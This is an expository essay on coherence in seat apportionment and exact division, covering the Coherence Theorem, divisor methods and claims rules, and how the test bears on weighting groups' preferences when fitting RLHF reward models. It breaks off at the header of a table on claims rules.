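# Coherence as a test for AI value aggregation: does a fair split stay fair when some of the groups are taken alone?

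## Dividing seats and combining preferences: the background

A rule for dividing something is coherent if, whenever some of the claimants pool what they received and apply the rule again among themselves, each gets the same amount as before. Suppose three community groups share a budget of €240,000 in proportion to membership. Group A has 60 members and groups B and C have 20 each, so A gets €144,000 and the other two get €48,000 each. If C leaves with its share, A and B have €192,000 between them. A has three quarters of the remaining members, so it again gets €144,000 and B again gets €48,000, and neither has a reason to reopen the settlement.

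Suppose the groups had instead agreed to split half the budget equally and the other half by membership. A then gets €112,000, and B and C get €64,000 each. If C leaves with its €64,000 and A and B apply the same rule to the remaining €176,000, A gets €110,000 and B gets €66,000. This moves €2,000 from A to B, although neither group's membership has changed and C took only what the rule assigned it.

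Developers of AI systems also combine the claims of many groups when they train a model on the judgements of people who disagree about what a good answer is. Whether their methods should have to pass the same test depends on what those methods produce. The comparison starts with the division of seats in a parliament, which is the oldest and best-studied kind.

### Exact shares and rounding

Apportionment is the division of a fixed number of identical, indivisible things among claimants whose claims differ in strength. The claimants may be parties, with votes as their entitlements, or states, with populations as theirs. The number of seats is the house size. If the house has $h$ seats and the entitlements are $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the exact share of claimant $i$ is

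$$q_i = h \cdot \frac{v_i}{v_1 + \dots + v_n}.$$

If three parties win 53,000, 24,000 and 23,000 votes in an election for ten seats, their exact shares are 5.3, 2.4 and 2.3 seats. Exact shares are seldom whole numbers, as *Inverse optimization for divisor methods of apportionment* (2026) points out, but seats can't be divided. Rounding each share to the nearest whole number can assign too few seats or too many. Here it gives 5, 2 and 2, which leaves one seat unassigned. Shares of 4.6, 3.6 and 1.8 would round to 5, 4 and 2, one seat more than the ten available.

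Every apportionment method essentially scales the entitlements and then rounds them. Palomares, Pukelsheim and Ramírez (2016), in *The whole and its parts*, sort the methods by which of these two steps is flexible. The largest remainder method keeps the scaling fixed. It rounds the exact shares down and gives the left-over seats to the parties with the largest fractions. In the example, the second party has the largest fraction, 0.4, so the result is 5, 3 and 2. A divisor method keeps the rounding rule fixed and adjusts the scaling. It divides all the vote counts by a common number chosen so that the rounded quotients add up to the house size.

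Different rounding rules then give different parliaments. Jefferson's method rounds every quotient down. A divisor of 8,500 gives quotients of about 6.2, 2.8 and 2.7, which round down to 6, 2 and 2 seats. Adams's method rounds every quotient up. A divisor of 11,750 gives about 4.5, 2.04 and 1.96, which round up to 5, 3 and 2 seats. The methods of Dean, Hill and Webster set the threshold for rounding up between these extremes. The threshold matters most to small regions, for which one extra seat is a large relative gain. Under Adams, Dean and Hill, every region with any population gets at least one seat, provided there are at least as many seats as populated regions.

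Two other features of seat rules also apply when preferences replace votes. The first is homogeneity, which means that multiplying every entitlement by the same positive number doesn't change the result, so a rule gives the same answer for vote counts as for percentages. The second is that ties are possible. If two parties with equal votes share an odd number of seats, either could equally well receive the extra seat. Palomares and colleagues therefore define a rule's result as a set of seat allocations, which usually has one member but sometimes has more.

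### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers cannot fully specify what makes a language model's answer good. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) attributes the move from written specifications to learned evaluation to the fact that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps, following the recipe OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of outputs for the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices, which gives any output a single score. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training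 makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Much of the recent growth in that process has come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, which don't require asking anyone for a preference. According to Lambert, preference training is still used for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People can disagree about these without either side being wrong.

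The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 used it to estimate the "playing strengths" of competitors in a tournament, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. If $r(x)$ and $r(y)$ are the scores of two outputs, the chance that a person prefers $x$ to $y$ is

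$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores affects the predicted choices, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Scores of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 101 and 100.

To fit the scores, the developer assigns a loss to every recorded choice. When someone chose $x$ over $y$, the loss is

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}\right),$$

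which is small if the reward model already puts $x$ well above $y$ and large if it puts $x$ well below. Training adds up these losses over all the comparisons in the dataset and looks for the scores that make the total smallest.

Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers, X and Y, and 75 of them prefer X. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the total loss is 69.3. A gap of 3 points in favour of X raises the loss to 79.9, because the 25 choices of Y now add much more to it. The minimum is 56.2, at a gap of 1.10, where the formula predicts a 75% chance of choosing X. With only two answers to score, the fitted gap therefore reflects only the proportion of people who prefer each one. But a real reward model uses one set of parameters to score every possible output, including outputs that nobody has compared, so a change that improves the fit on one comparison can worsen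 it on another.

The last step can turn a moderate gap into a lopsided result. The standard training objective rewards high scores and penalises the model for moving away from where it started. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. If X and Y were equally likely before, then at $\beta = 1$ the trained model gives X 75% of the time, which matches the split among the people. At $\beta = 5$ it gives X 99.6% of the time, even though a quarter of the people preferred Y.

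### Group weights

So far, the 100 comparisons have not been attributed to particular people. Standard practice treats the people who supply them as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noise around a shared truth. Halpern and colleagues object that when people really disagree, fitting a reward model amounts to aggregating their preferences, and the statistical procedure hides the trade-offs between those preferences.

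Let the comparisons come from groups of the same sizes as in the budget example, one from each member. In group A, 54 of 60 people prefer X. In group B, 16 of 20 do, and in group C only 5 of 20. Together that is the same 75 out of 100. Write $L_g$ for the average loss over the comparisons that group $g$ supplied. The objective is then a weighted sum,

$$L(r) = w_A L_A(r) + w_B L_B(r) + w_C L_C(r),$$

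and pooling all the comparisons into one dataset amounts to choosing weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Nobody has to decide on those numbers, since they follow from who supplied how much data. This is how a large group comes to dominate. *PAFO* (2026), a proposal for reward models that serve minorities better, starts from the observation that a model trained on the full mixed dataset tends to learn the majority's preferences. The remedy it proposes is further training on each minority's own data, which yields a separate model for each group.

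Changing the groups' weights changes the scores, even when the judgements stay the same. With equal weights for the three groups, the best fit predicts a 65% preference for X, and the gap between the scores of X and Y shrinks from 1.10 to 0.62. If C has a weight of two thirds and the others one sixth each, the predicted preference for X falls to 45%, so Y scores higher than X.

Some developers of training methods set such weights on purpose. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, average the loss within each person first, so that supplying more comparisons doesn't give anyone more influence. They then weight each person by their chance of being picked in a lottery for a citizens' panel with quotas that match the adult population of the United States. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the objective homogeneous in the same sense as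 a seat rule, so doubling every weight changes nothing. In tests on Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, they measured behaviour against a 75-clause constitution that a representative American panel had helped to write. Weighted training beat unweighted training under all six ranking methods they tried. Training only on the 145 members of one panel drawn by the lottery did better still.

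A weight need not express an entitlement at all. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, let the weights move during training, towards whichever groups the model currently fits worst. This protects the worst-off group, though they acknowledge that it can lower average performance. In their scheme a group's weight depends on how the training is going, and a group whose preferences are hard to learn can end up with more influence than its size or any agreed claim would justify. (Both Ramesh's team and Sana's skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The loss has the same logistic form, and the scores are implicit in the language model's own probabilities.)

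### One object for all the groups

A fixed group weight closely resembles an entitlement, since it measures the strength of a claim and only its size relative to the other weights matters. The outcomes are different, however. An apportionment divides seats among parties so that the numbers add up to the house size, and one party's seats can be set aside while the rest are considered on their own. A reward model is a single object that all the groups share. Dai and Fleisig (2024) draw a similar contrast between reward models and elections in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. They note that an election picks a winner from a fixed list of candidates, while a reward model must score any output, including ones that no evaluator has seen.

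The coherence test from the budget example cannot be applied directly to the comparisons of X and Y. If group C withdraws, the developer fits the reward model again to the data from A and B. Of their 80 choices, 70 favour X, so the gap rises from 1.10 to 1.95. This large change does not show a failure of coherence, because the test needs a total that A and B received together and could now divide again. In the budget example that total was €176,000. The gap of 1.10 was never made up of separate parts for A, B and C, so it provides no such total. A fraction of the model's answers or each group's gain in utility might serve instead, and the choice would determine what the test requires.

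Coherence is the whole-to-part test. A division rule passes if, when it is reapplied to only some of the claimants and the total they received together, each of them gets the same amount as before. Separability is the part-to-whole test. A ranking rule passes if, whenever it ranks one option above another for each of two separate groups, it also does so for the two groups combined.

The first test, coherence, comes from apportionment. Michel Balinski and Peyton Young, whom Palomares and colleagues quote, held that "every part of a fair division should be fair". The chapter *Apportionment* presents the idea as a complaint that claimants might bring. Once the seats are allocated, any subset of regions could reasonably ask whether their seats are fairly divided among them, considered as a separate group. The second test, separability, comes from voting theory, where a closely related condition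 is called consistency. If a rule picks the same winner in every part of the electorate, it should pick that winner for the whole. Dai and Fleisig adapt this to reward models by asking that an output which scores higher for every sufficiently large subset of people also score higher for the whole population. Coherence can be applied only after someone has specified what each group received. Separability needs only rankings, so it applies directly to a reward model, and models fitted to pooled comparisons of three or more outputs can fail it.

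## The coherence test for seats and what it rules out

We can count the seats each claimant received, so testing a rule for coherence takes only arithmetic. The largest remainder method fails the test even in a five-seat house. Suppose three states, Small, Middle and Large, have exact shares of 0.4, 1.35 and 3.25 seats. Rounding down gives them 0, 1 and 3 seats, which leaves one over. Small has the largest fraction, so it gets that seat, and the result is 1, 1 and 3.

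Small and Middle now hold two seats between them. If they apply the same method to those two seats, their exact shares are 0.46 and 1.54. Rounding down gives 0 and 1, but this time Middle has the larger fraction, so the result is 0 and 2. Small loses its only seat to Middle, although neither population has changed.

The problem comes from comparing fractions, because their order can change whenever all the shares grow or shrink by the same factor. Small and Middle had exact shares worth 1.75 seats in total but received 2, so the recalculation multiplies both shares by about 1.14. This adds 0.06 to Small's share and 0.19 to Middle's, which puts Middle's fraction ahead.

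Webster's method, the divisor method that rounds every quotient to the nearest whole number, avoids this. Dividing the three shares by 0.92 gives 0.43, 1.47 and 3.53, which round to 0, 1 and 4. The table shows the results when each pair of states re-divides its combined seats by each method.

| Pair | Largest remainder: seats held | Largest remainder: recalculated | Webster: seats held | Webster: recalculated |
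|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and Middle | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Small and Large | 1, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Middle and Large | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |

Webster's method passes for every pair because the divisor 0.92 still works when a state is removed. Each state's quotient depends only on its own entitlement and the divisor, so the remaining states keep the same quotients and rounded numbers, and their total doesn't change. The same argument applies to every divisor method.

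The allocation 1, 1 and 3 is fine in itself. Adams's method, which rounds every quotient up, also produces it and is coherent. When Small and Middle divide two seats between them, Adams's method gives them one each. Coherence is a property of a rule across many problems, so a single allocation can't show whether the rule behind it is coherent.

### When a new state joins

The same example in reverse gives the new states paradox. Suppose Small and Middle are at first the only states, and the largest remainder method gives Small none of the house's two seats and Middle both. Large then joins, and the house grows by three seats, the number Large receives. Small and Middle still share two seats, but the method now gives them one each.

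The United States encountered this paradox in 1907, when Oklahoma became a state. Oklahoma's fair share was five seats, so the House grew from 386 members to 391. Recalculating the whole apportionment by the largest remainder method then moved a seat from New York to Maine, even though neither state's population figure had changed and Oklahoma had received only the seats added for it.

Balinski and Young (1977), in *Stability, Coalitions, and Schisms in Proportional Representation Systems*, call a solution "secession-proof" if it survives the departure of some claimants with their seats. In their example, six parties share 100,000 votes, and the three smallest have 14,614, 9,225 and 3,292. The largest remainder method gives these three parties 5, 4 and 1 seats in a house of 36, but 6, 3 and 1 in a house of 39. They hold ten seats in both houses but divide them differently. If the three apply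 the method to ten seats on their own, they get 5, 4 and 1, so in the larger house the party with 9,225 votes would have reason to ask the three to redivide their seats.

### The definition, with ties

Ties can give a rule more than one result, so let $A(h; v)$ be the set of results that a rule $A$ returns for $h$ seats and entitlements $v = (v_1, \dots, v_n)$. Let $x$ be any result in that set, and let $I$ be any subset of the claimants. Under $x$, the claimants in $I$ together hold $h_I = \sum_{i \in I} x_i$ seats. Palomares and colleagues define coherence by two clauses that must both hold for every such $x$ and $I$.

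The partial-problem clause requires the seats of the claimants in $I$ to be a valid result when the rule is applied to them alone:

$$(x_i)_{i \in I} \in A\big(h_I; (v_i)_{i \in I}\big).$$

The substitution clause covers ties. If the rule also accepts another division of the $h_I$ seats among the claimants in $I$, then substituting that division into $x$, with everyone else's seats unchanged, must produce another member of $A(h; v)$.

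Suppose three parties with equal votes share four seats. One party has to get two seats, so the possible results are (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2). In (2, 1, 1), the first two parties hold three seats, which they could equally well divide 1 and 2. If a rule allows (2, 1, 1), the substitution clause therefore requires it to allow (1, 2, 1) as well. Without this clause, a rule could allow both ways of dividing three seats when the two parties are alone, but only one of them when the third party is present.

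Balinski and Young called this test uniformity, Young later called it consistency, and a 2003 article by Balinski popularised the name "coherence". "Consistency" has another meaning in voting theory, which is one reason to prefer "coherence".

### The Coherence Theorem

Every divisor method is coherent. More surprisingly, among seat rules that meet a few modest conditions, essentially only divisor methods are coherent. Aanund Hylland proved a version of this converse in 1978, and Balinski and Young independently proved another in the same year. In the version by Palomares and colleagues, if a coherent rule is anonymous, balanced, concordant, homogeneous and strongly exact, then some divisor method accepts every result the rule returns.

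The first four conditions are anonymity, balance, concordance and homogeneity. A rule is anonymous if reordering the claimants reorders their seats in the same way and has no other effect. It is balanced if claimants with equal entitlements never differ by more than one seat. It is concordant if a claimant with a larger entitlement never gets fewer seats than one with a smaller entitlement. Homogeneity, as before, means that only the ratios between entitlements matter.

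Strong exactness requires that if the entitlements are whole numbers that add up to the house size, the rule must return those numbers and nothing else. It must also return them for all entitlements close enough to those numbers, with zero entitlements staying at zero. This second requirement excludes rules that return the right numbers only when the entitlements are exactly whole. One such rule rounds shares down and gives the left-over seats to the largest parties. With six seats and exact shares of 4 and 2, it returns 4 and 2. With shares of 4.001 and 1.999, it returns 5 and 1, and it keeps doing so however close the shares come to 4 and 2.

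When there is a tie, the theorem allows a rule to accept only some of the results that the divisor method accepts. Under Spanish electoral law, for example, when two quotients fall exactly on their rounding thresholds and only one seat is left, the party with more votes gets it. This rule is still coherent, and it agrees with a divisor method whenever there is no tie. If a rule that satisfies the theorem is also complete, meaning that it accepts every result it returns for entitlements arbitrarily close to the actual ones, it must be a divisor method even in ties.

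In *Note on axiomatic properties of apportionment methods for proportional representation systems*, Palomares, Pukelsheim and Ramírez (2022) removed conditions to isolate the role of coherence. Anonymity and balance are unnecessary, since they follow from coherence and the other conditions. Each of the rest is needed. The largest remainder method satisfies all of them except coherence, so only coherence excludes it.

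Exactness matters just as much as coherence in keeping the result proportional, because a coherent rule can almost ignore the size of the claims. A round-robin rule, which deals out seats one at a time from the strongest party to the weakest and then starts again, is coherent but uses only the order of the parties. With 53,000, 24,000 and 23,000 votes and ten seats, it gives 4, 3 and 3. Another coherent rule, used in Macau, divides votes by a common number and then applies thresholds that double with every seat (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Applied to the German election of 2017, with 598 seats, it would have given the largest party 87 seats and the smallest of the seven parties 84, although their exact shares were 168.45 and 38.83. Under either rule, two claimants have no reason to reopen the division between them, since the rule would produce the same division again.

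### From coherence to a divisor method

The proof first shows that coherence prevents certain perverse changes in the result. It then finds the rounding thresholds from pairs of claimants and shows that these thresholds determine the result when there are more than two. *Securing System Consistency* (Pukelsheim, 2017) prepares for the theorem in the same way, by showing that coherent methods are monotone in both house size and vote ratios.

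#### More seats never cost a claimant a seat

A rule is house-size monotone if enlarging the house doesn't take seats away from anyone, with some allowance for ties. The largest remainder method lacks this property too. In 1881 it would have given Alabama 8 seats in a house of 299 and only 7 in a house of 300, a result now known as the Alabama paradox.

Coherence rules this out. For two claimants, suppose the rule gives them $(y_1, y_2)$ when they share $h$ seats and $(z_1, z_2)$ when they share $h + 1$. Now add an identical twin of each claimant, and let the four share $2h + 1$ seats. Balance keeps each claimant within one seat of their twin, so the original pair and the pair of twins differ by at most two seats. If either pair held $h - 1$ seats or fewer, the four together would hold at most $2h$. One pair must therefore hold $h$ seats and the other $h + 1$.

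The partial-problem clause makes each pair's seats a valid result for that pair alone. The substitution clause then lets $(y_1, y_2)$ replace the result for the pair with $h$ seats and $(z_1, z_2)$ replace the result for the pair with $h + 1$. In the combined valid result, $y_1$ and $z_1$ are the seats of twins, so they differ by at most one, and the same is true of $y_2$ and $z_2$. Since $z_1 + z_2$ is one more than $y_1 + y_2$, neither claimant can have lost a seat. If $z_1$ were $y_1 - 1$, for example, $z_2$ would have to be $y_2 + 2$, which is more than one seat away from $y_2$.

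With more than two claimants, suppose that adding a seat to the house takes a seat from one claimant while another gains. If the combined total of those two rose, the two-claimant result rules out the loss, and if it fell, the same result rules out the gain. If the total stayed the same, the old and new divisions are both valid for the pair, so the substitution clause allows the old one to be restored. The remaining claimants then have one more seat to divide among themselves, and the same argument applies to that smaller problem.

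#### Growing support never reverses the result

Vote-ratio monotonicity applies to two elections for a house of the same size. If claimant 1's entitlement rises relative to claimant 2's from the first election to the second, claimant 1 must not lose seats while claimant 2 gains them.

The proof again combines the two situations into one. Let four claimants with entitlements $t$, 1, $s$ and 1 share $2h$ seats, where $t$ is greater than $s$. Concordance gives the claimant with $t$ at least as many seats as the one with $s$, and balance keeps the two claimants with entitlement 1 within one seat of each other, so the pair with $t$ and 1 holds at least half of the seats. If it holds exactly half, the results under comparison can replace the two pairs, and concordance then shows that the claimant with $t$ gets at least as many seats as the claimant with $s$. If the pair holds more than half, house-size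 monotonicity accounts for the difference between its seats and $h$. Therefore, when the relative support of two claimants changes, the one that gains support can't lose seats while the other gains them. The partial-problem clause extends this to any number of claimants.

#### Two claimants fix the thresholds

A divisor method has thresholds $s(1), s(2), s(3), \dots$, where $s(n)$ is the smallest quotient at which a claimant can receive its $n$th seat. The theorem doesn't assume that a coherent rule has thresholds, so the proof has to construct them.

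It does so with a reference claimant whose entitlement is 1. For each $n$, let $t(n)$ be the smallest entitlement, or more precisely the greatest lower bound, with which another claimant wins $n$ seats against the reference claimant in a house of $n + 1$. Under Webster's method the first values are

$$t(1) = \tfrac{1}{3}, \quad t(2) = 1, \quad t(3) = \tfrac{5}{3}, \quad t(4) = \tfrac{7}{3}.$$

If the claimant's entitlement is 5/3, for example, the exact shares of four seats are 2.5 and 1.5, so the claimant can only just win three seats.

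These contests against one reference claimant also settle contests between any other two. The key result is that if

$$\frac{v_1}{v_2} > \frac{t(n)}{t(m)},$$

then claimant 2 can't hold an $m$th seat while claimant 1 still lacks an $n$th. To see why, rescale the two entitlements so that the first lies just above $t(n)$ and the second just below $t(m)$. This is possible because of homogeneity. Then bring in the reference claimant and let all three share $n + m$ seats. If the reference claimant gets two seats or more, claimant 1 must have at least $n$, because its entitlement is above $t(n)$. That leaves claimant 2 with at most $m - 2$. If the reference claimant gets one seat or none, claimant 2 can have at most $m - 1$, because its entitlement is below $t(m)$, and claimant 1 must have at least $n$. Coherence carries this conclusion back to claimants 1 and 2 alone, and house-size monotonicity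 extends it to houses of other sizes.

Strong exactness then puts the thresholds in the right places. It implies that

$$\frac{t(n)}{t(m)} < \frac{n}{m - 1} \quad \text{for all } n \geq 1 \text{ and } m \geq 2.$$

If this failed for some $n$ and $m$, the rule would violate strong exactness for two claimants with entitlements $m - 1$ and $n$. Strong exactness requires them to receive exactly $m - 1$ and $n$ seats, even after a tiny increase in the first entitlement. But that increase would push the ratio of the entitlements past $t(m)/t(n)$, so the rule would allocate the seats differently.

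This inequality implies that $t(n)/n$ approaches a limit $L$ as $n$ grows. Each threshold $s(n) = t(n)/L$ then lies between $n - 1$ and $n$, as the threshold of a rounding rule should. For Webster's method, $L$ is 2/3, and dividing the values above by 2/3 gives 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

#### The thresholds fix the whole rule

Now take any number of claimants and any result $x$ of the rule. By the partial-problem clause, every pair of claimants has divided its own seats correctly. The two-claimant result therefore applies to every pair $i$ and $j$ in which $j$ has at least one seat:

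$$\frac{v_i}{s(x_i + 1)} \leq \frac{v_j}{s(x_j)}.$$

The left side measures the strength of $i$'s claim to one more seat, and the right side measures the strength of $j$'s claim to the last seat it received. So no group has a stronger claim to another seat than any other group has to a seat it already holds.

Let $d$ be a number between the largest of the left-hand values and the smallest of the right-hand values. Then $v_i/d$ lies between $s(x_i)$ and $s(x_i + 1)$ for every claimant, so by definition $x$ is the result of a divisor method with divisor $d$.

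In the five-seat example, the result 0, 1 and 4 satisfies the inequality under Webster's thresholds. The claims to a further seat are 0.80 for Small, 0.90 for Middle and 0.72 for Large, and the weakest claim to a seat already held is Large's claim to its fourth, at 0.93. Any divisor between 0.90 and 0.93 therefore works, including the 0.92 used above. The result 1, 1 and 3 violates the inequality because Small's claim to its seat is only 0.80, while Middle and Large have claims of 0.90 and 0.93 to another. The largest remainder method failed in the same two pairs, Small with Middle and Small with Large.

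### What depends on whole numbers and on homogeneity

This argument requires indivisible seats. Balance is a useful condition because two unequal allotments must differ by at least one seat, and the counting arguments with twins depend on that. A threshold is also where a claimant's allotment jumps by a whole seat. If two claimants divide a sum of money, a slight increase in one entitlement can produce a slight increase in the payment, so there are no jumps from which to recover a rounding rule. Several quite different rules for dividing money are coherent. A fraction of a model's answers is also continuous, so the theorem can't be applied to it as it stands.

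The proof uses homogeneity whenever it replaces two entitlements with their ratio. Without homogeneity, a coherent rule could still depend on the absolute number of votes. Palomares and colleagues construct an example in which the threshold for a claimant's $n$th seat is $n - 1 + 1/v$, where $v$ is its own vote count. With votes of 10 and 1, the rule splits five seats 5 to 0. With votes of 100 and 10, it splits them 4 to 1. The ratio of votes is the same, but the second claimant's threshold for its first seat has fallen from 1 to 0.1. The rule is still coherent because each claimant's threshold depends only on its own votes and stays the same when others leave.

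Balinski and Young (1980), in *The Theory of Apportionment*, prove a broader theorem without assuming homogeneity or proportionality. If a rule satisfies anonymity and balance, it is coherent if and only if it is a rank-index method. Such a method hands out seats one at a time, each to the claimant with the highest priority. A claimant's priority $r(v, a)$ depends on its entitlement $v$ and the number of seats $a$ it already has, and it falls as $a$ rises. In a divisor method, the priority has the special form $v/s(a + 1)$.

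Coherence itself makes the division between two claimants depend only on their entitlements and their combined number of seats. The other conditions then turn the priorities into quotients and place the thresholds between successive whole numbers.

### Webster's method as the extension of ordinary rounding

The Coherence Theorem leaves an infinite family of divisor methods. One way to choose among them is to start with two claimants, where the obvious procedure is to compute the exact shares and round each to the nearest whole number. Unless both shares are whole, their fractional parts add up to one, so one share rounds up and the other rounds down, except in a tie at exactly one half. Webster's method and the largest remainder method both do this for two claimants, and can give different results only when there are three or more.

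Webster's method is the only coherent way to extend this procedure to any number of claimants. Palomares and colleagues credit the result to Young's 1994 book *Equity*, and the main step takes only a few lines. Suppose a coherent rule gives claimants $i$ and $j$ seats $x_i$ and $x_j$, with $x_j$ at least 1. By coherence, these must also be the numbers that ordinary rounding gives the two claimants on their own. The exact share of claimant $i$ can therefore be at most half a seat above $x_i$:

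$$(x_i + x_j)\frac{v_i}{v_i + v_j} \leq x_i + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

$$\frac{v_i}{x_i + \frac{1}{2}} \leq \frac{v_j}{x_j - \frac{1}{2}}.$$

This is the inequality from the end of the proof, with Webster's thresholds $s(n) = n - \frac{1}{2}$. Since it holds for every pair, the result must be a Webster result. The largest remainder method agrees with Webster's method for two claimants, but it can split the same seats between them differently when a third is present.

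Other divisor methods are also coherent, but they use different rules for dividing seats between two claimants. Jefferson's method, for instance, turns exact shares of 3.4 and 0.6 into 4 seats and 0. The coherence test doesn't determine whether that split is acceptable. Balinski and Young treat that as a question of bias.

They applied five divisor methods to the populations from nineteen American censuses and compared seats per head in the smallest third of the states with seats per head in the largest third. They left out very small states so that the guarantee of one seat per state would not distort the comparison. On average, Adams's method favoured the small states by 18.31%, Hill's by 3.38% and Webster's by 0.26%, while Jefferson's favoured the large states by 18.78%. The historical record thus supports Webster's method, the one that ordinary rounding picks out, but for reasons unrelated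 to subsets of states.

### How far a result can be from the exact shares

Requiring coherence means giving up the guarantee of staying within quota, which is that each claimant gets its exact share rounded either down or up. The largest remainder method always stays within quota, but no divisor method does so in every problem.

An example in Balinski and Young's 1980 paper shows how Jefferson's method can break the limit. Six states with a total of 100,000 inhabitants share 36 seats. The largest has 27,744 inhabitants, so its exact share is 9.988 seats. Dividing each population by 2,520 and rounding down gives the states 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 seats. The largest state's 11 seats are more than one seat above its exact share.

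No choice of thresholds eliminates the problem. Balinski and Young show that among coherent, anonymous rules that meet their basic conditions, Jefferson's is the only one that never gives a claimant less than its exact share rounded down, and Adams's is the only one that never gives more than the exact share rounded up. Since these are different methods, no such rule can offer both guarantees.

Webster's method comes closest to always staying within quota. It does so when there are three claimants or fewer, and Balinski and Young consider violations with more claimants extremely unlikely in practice, though they are easy to construct. For example, suppose one state has 94% of the population and three others have 2% each, in a house of 28 seats. The exact shares are 26.32 seats for the large state and 0.56 for each small one. Dividing each state's percentage by 3.8 gives 24.74 and 0.53, which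 round to 25 and 1. The large state therefore receives 25 seats, 1.32 fewer than its exact share.

This is arguably fair to the large state, which already has 95% of its exact share. Giving it a twenty-sixth seat would leave one of the small states with none, while the other two, with the same population, kept one each. Balinski and Young make the same point about their own example, noting that losing a seat reduces a small state's representation per head far more than a large state's. On this view, a limit of one seat is too strict for large claimants and too loose for small ones, because one seat is a much smaller fraction of a large claimant's share.

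Webster's method does satisfy a weaker condition, called being near quota, which means that moving one seat from one state to another can never bring both closer to their exact shares. In the example, moving a seat to the large state would leave it 0.32 seats from its exact share instead of 1.32, but would leave the small state 0.56 seats from its share instead of 0.44. Webster's is the only divisor method that has this property in every problem.

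In 1977 Balinski and Young still wrote that staying within quota "seems essential", and they recommended a quota method as one of two good options. This method hands out seats in the same order as Jefferson's method but skips any claimant whose next seat would put it above its exact share rounded up. It preserves house-size monotonicity and keeps every claimant within quota, but it is not coherent. By 1980 they advised against it. They had found an example with four states and thirteen seats in which a state lost a seat after its population grew, though the other three populations had not changed.

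## When the amount can be divided exactly

Money needs no rounding, and proportional division of it always passes the coherence test. Let $E$ be the pool, $w_i$ the weight of claimant $i$ and $W$ the sum of all the weights, so that claimant $i$ gets $E w_i / W$. The members of any subset $I$ with total weight $W_I$ then hold $E W_I / W$ between them. If they divide that amount by weight, claimant $i$ gets

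$$\frac{E\,W_I}{W} \cdot \frac{w_i}{W_I} = \frac{E\,w_i}{W},$$

which is what it had before.

The proof still works if we replace each weight $w_i$ with $g(w_i)$, where $g$ is any positive function fixed in advance. Splitting the amount in proportion to the square roots of the weights, or to their squares, is therefore also coherent. For seats, coherence and a few modest conditions left only the divisor methods, which differ in how they round. When no rounding is needed, coherence doesn't even determine whether a claimant with four times the weight should get four times as much.

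### Powers of the weights and added constants

The three community groups, A, B and C, again have 60, 20 and 20 members and a budget of €240,000. Dividing the budget in proportion to the square roots of membership gives A €111,384 and B and C €64,308 each. If C leaves with its share, A and B have €175,692 between them, and dividing that the same way gives each the same amount as before.

Every fixed power of the weights is also homogeneous, because multiplying all the weights by $k$ multiplies all their $p$th powers by $k^p$, which cancels out of the shares. Homogeneity requires $g(kw)/g(w)$ to be the same for every $w$, and the only continuous functions that satisfy this are powers and their constant multiples. A power of 0 splits the pool equally, a power of 1 splits it in proportion to the weights, and powers in between favour small groups to varying degrees.

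Adding a constant to every weight keeps coherence but loses homogeneity. If the groups add 20 to each membership figure, they divide the budget in proportion to 80, 40 and 40, so A gets €120,000 and the others get €60,000 each. When C leaves with its share, A and B divide the remaining €180,000 in the ratio 2 to 1 and get the same amounts as before. But if someone doubles all the membership figures before the 20 is added, the adjusted weights become 140, 60 and 60, and A's payment rises to €129,231. Such a rule works only if everyone agrees on the unit for the weights.

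The constant must also stay the same when claimants leave. The rule that failed at the start splits half the budget equally and half by membership. This amounts to adding the average membership of the groups present to each group's own figure. That average is 33.3 for all three groups and 40 for A and B alone, so the constant changes when C leaves.

A power can also depend on which groups are present. *A Power-Weighted Variant of the EU27 Cambridge Compromise* (Grimmett, Oelbermann and Pukelsheim, 2011) proposes scaling down the populations of the larger EU member states, by raising populations to a power, before dividing the 751 seats of the European Parliament. The power is adjusted until the largest state gets exactly 96 seats. If that state left with its 96 seats, the same procedure would require a new power that gave 96 seats to the next-largest state.

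### Claims on a pool that is too small

Economists usually study exact division through claims problems, in which the claims add up to more than the pool. The standard case is dividing a bankrupt firm's assets among its creditors. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, traces the formal theory to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill, although Maimonides had described two of its main rules in the twelfth century. Unlike a weight, a claim is also the most its claimant may receive. No claimant may receive less than zero.

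The constrained equal awards rule gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim. The constrained equal losses rule makes everyone lose the same amount, except that nobody gets less than zero. The Talmud rule combines the two. It applies constrained equal awards to half of each claim if the pool is at most half of the total claims. If the pool is larger, the rule equalises losses, except that nobody loses more than half of their claim.

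*Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules for dividing 100 among claims of 10, 50 and 70. The table adds to that example the Talmud rule and division in proportion to the square roots of the claims, with each award capped at the claim. The last two columns show what happens when the claimant owed 10 leaves with their award.

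| Rule | Awards for claims of 10, 50 and 70 | Pool left for claims of 50 and 70 | Their recalculated awards |
|---|---|---|---|
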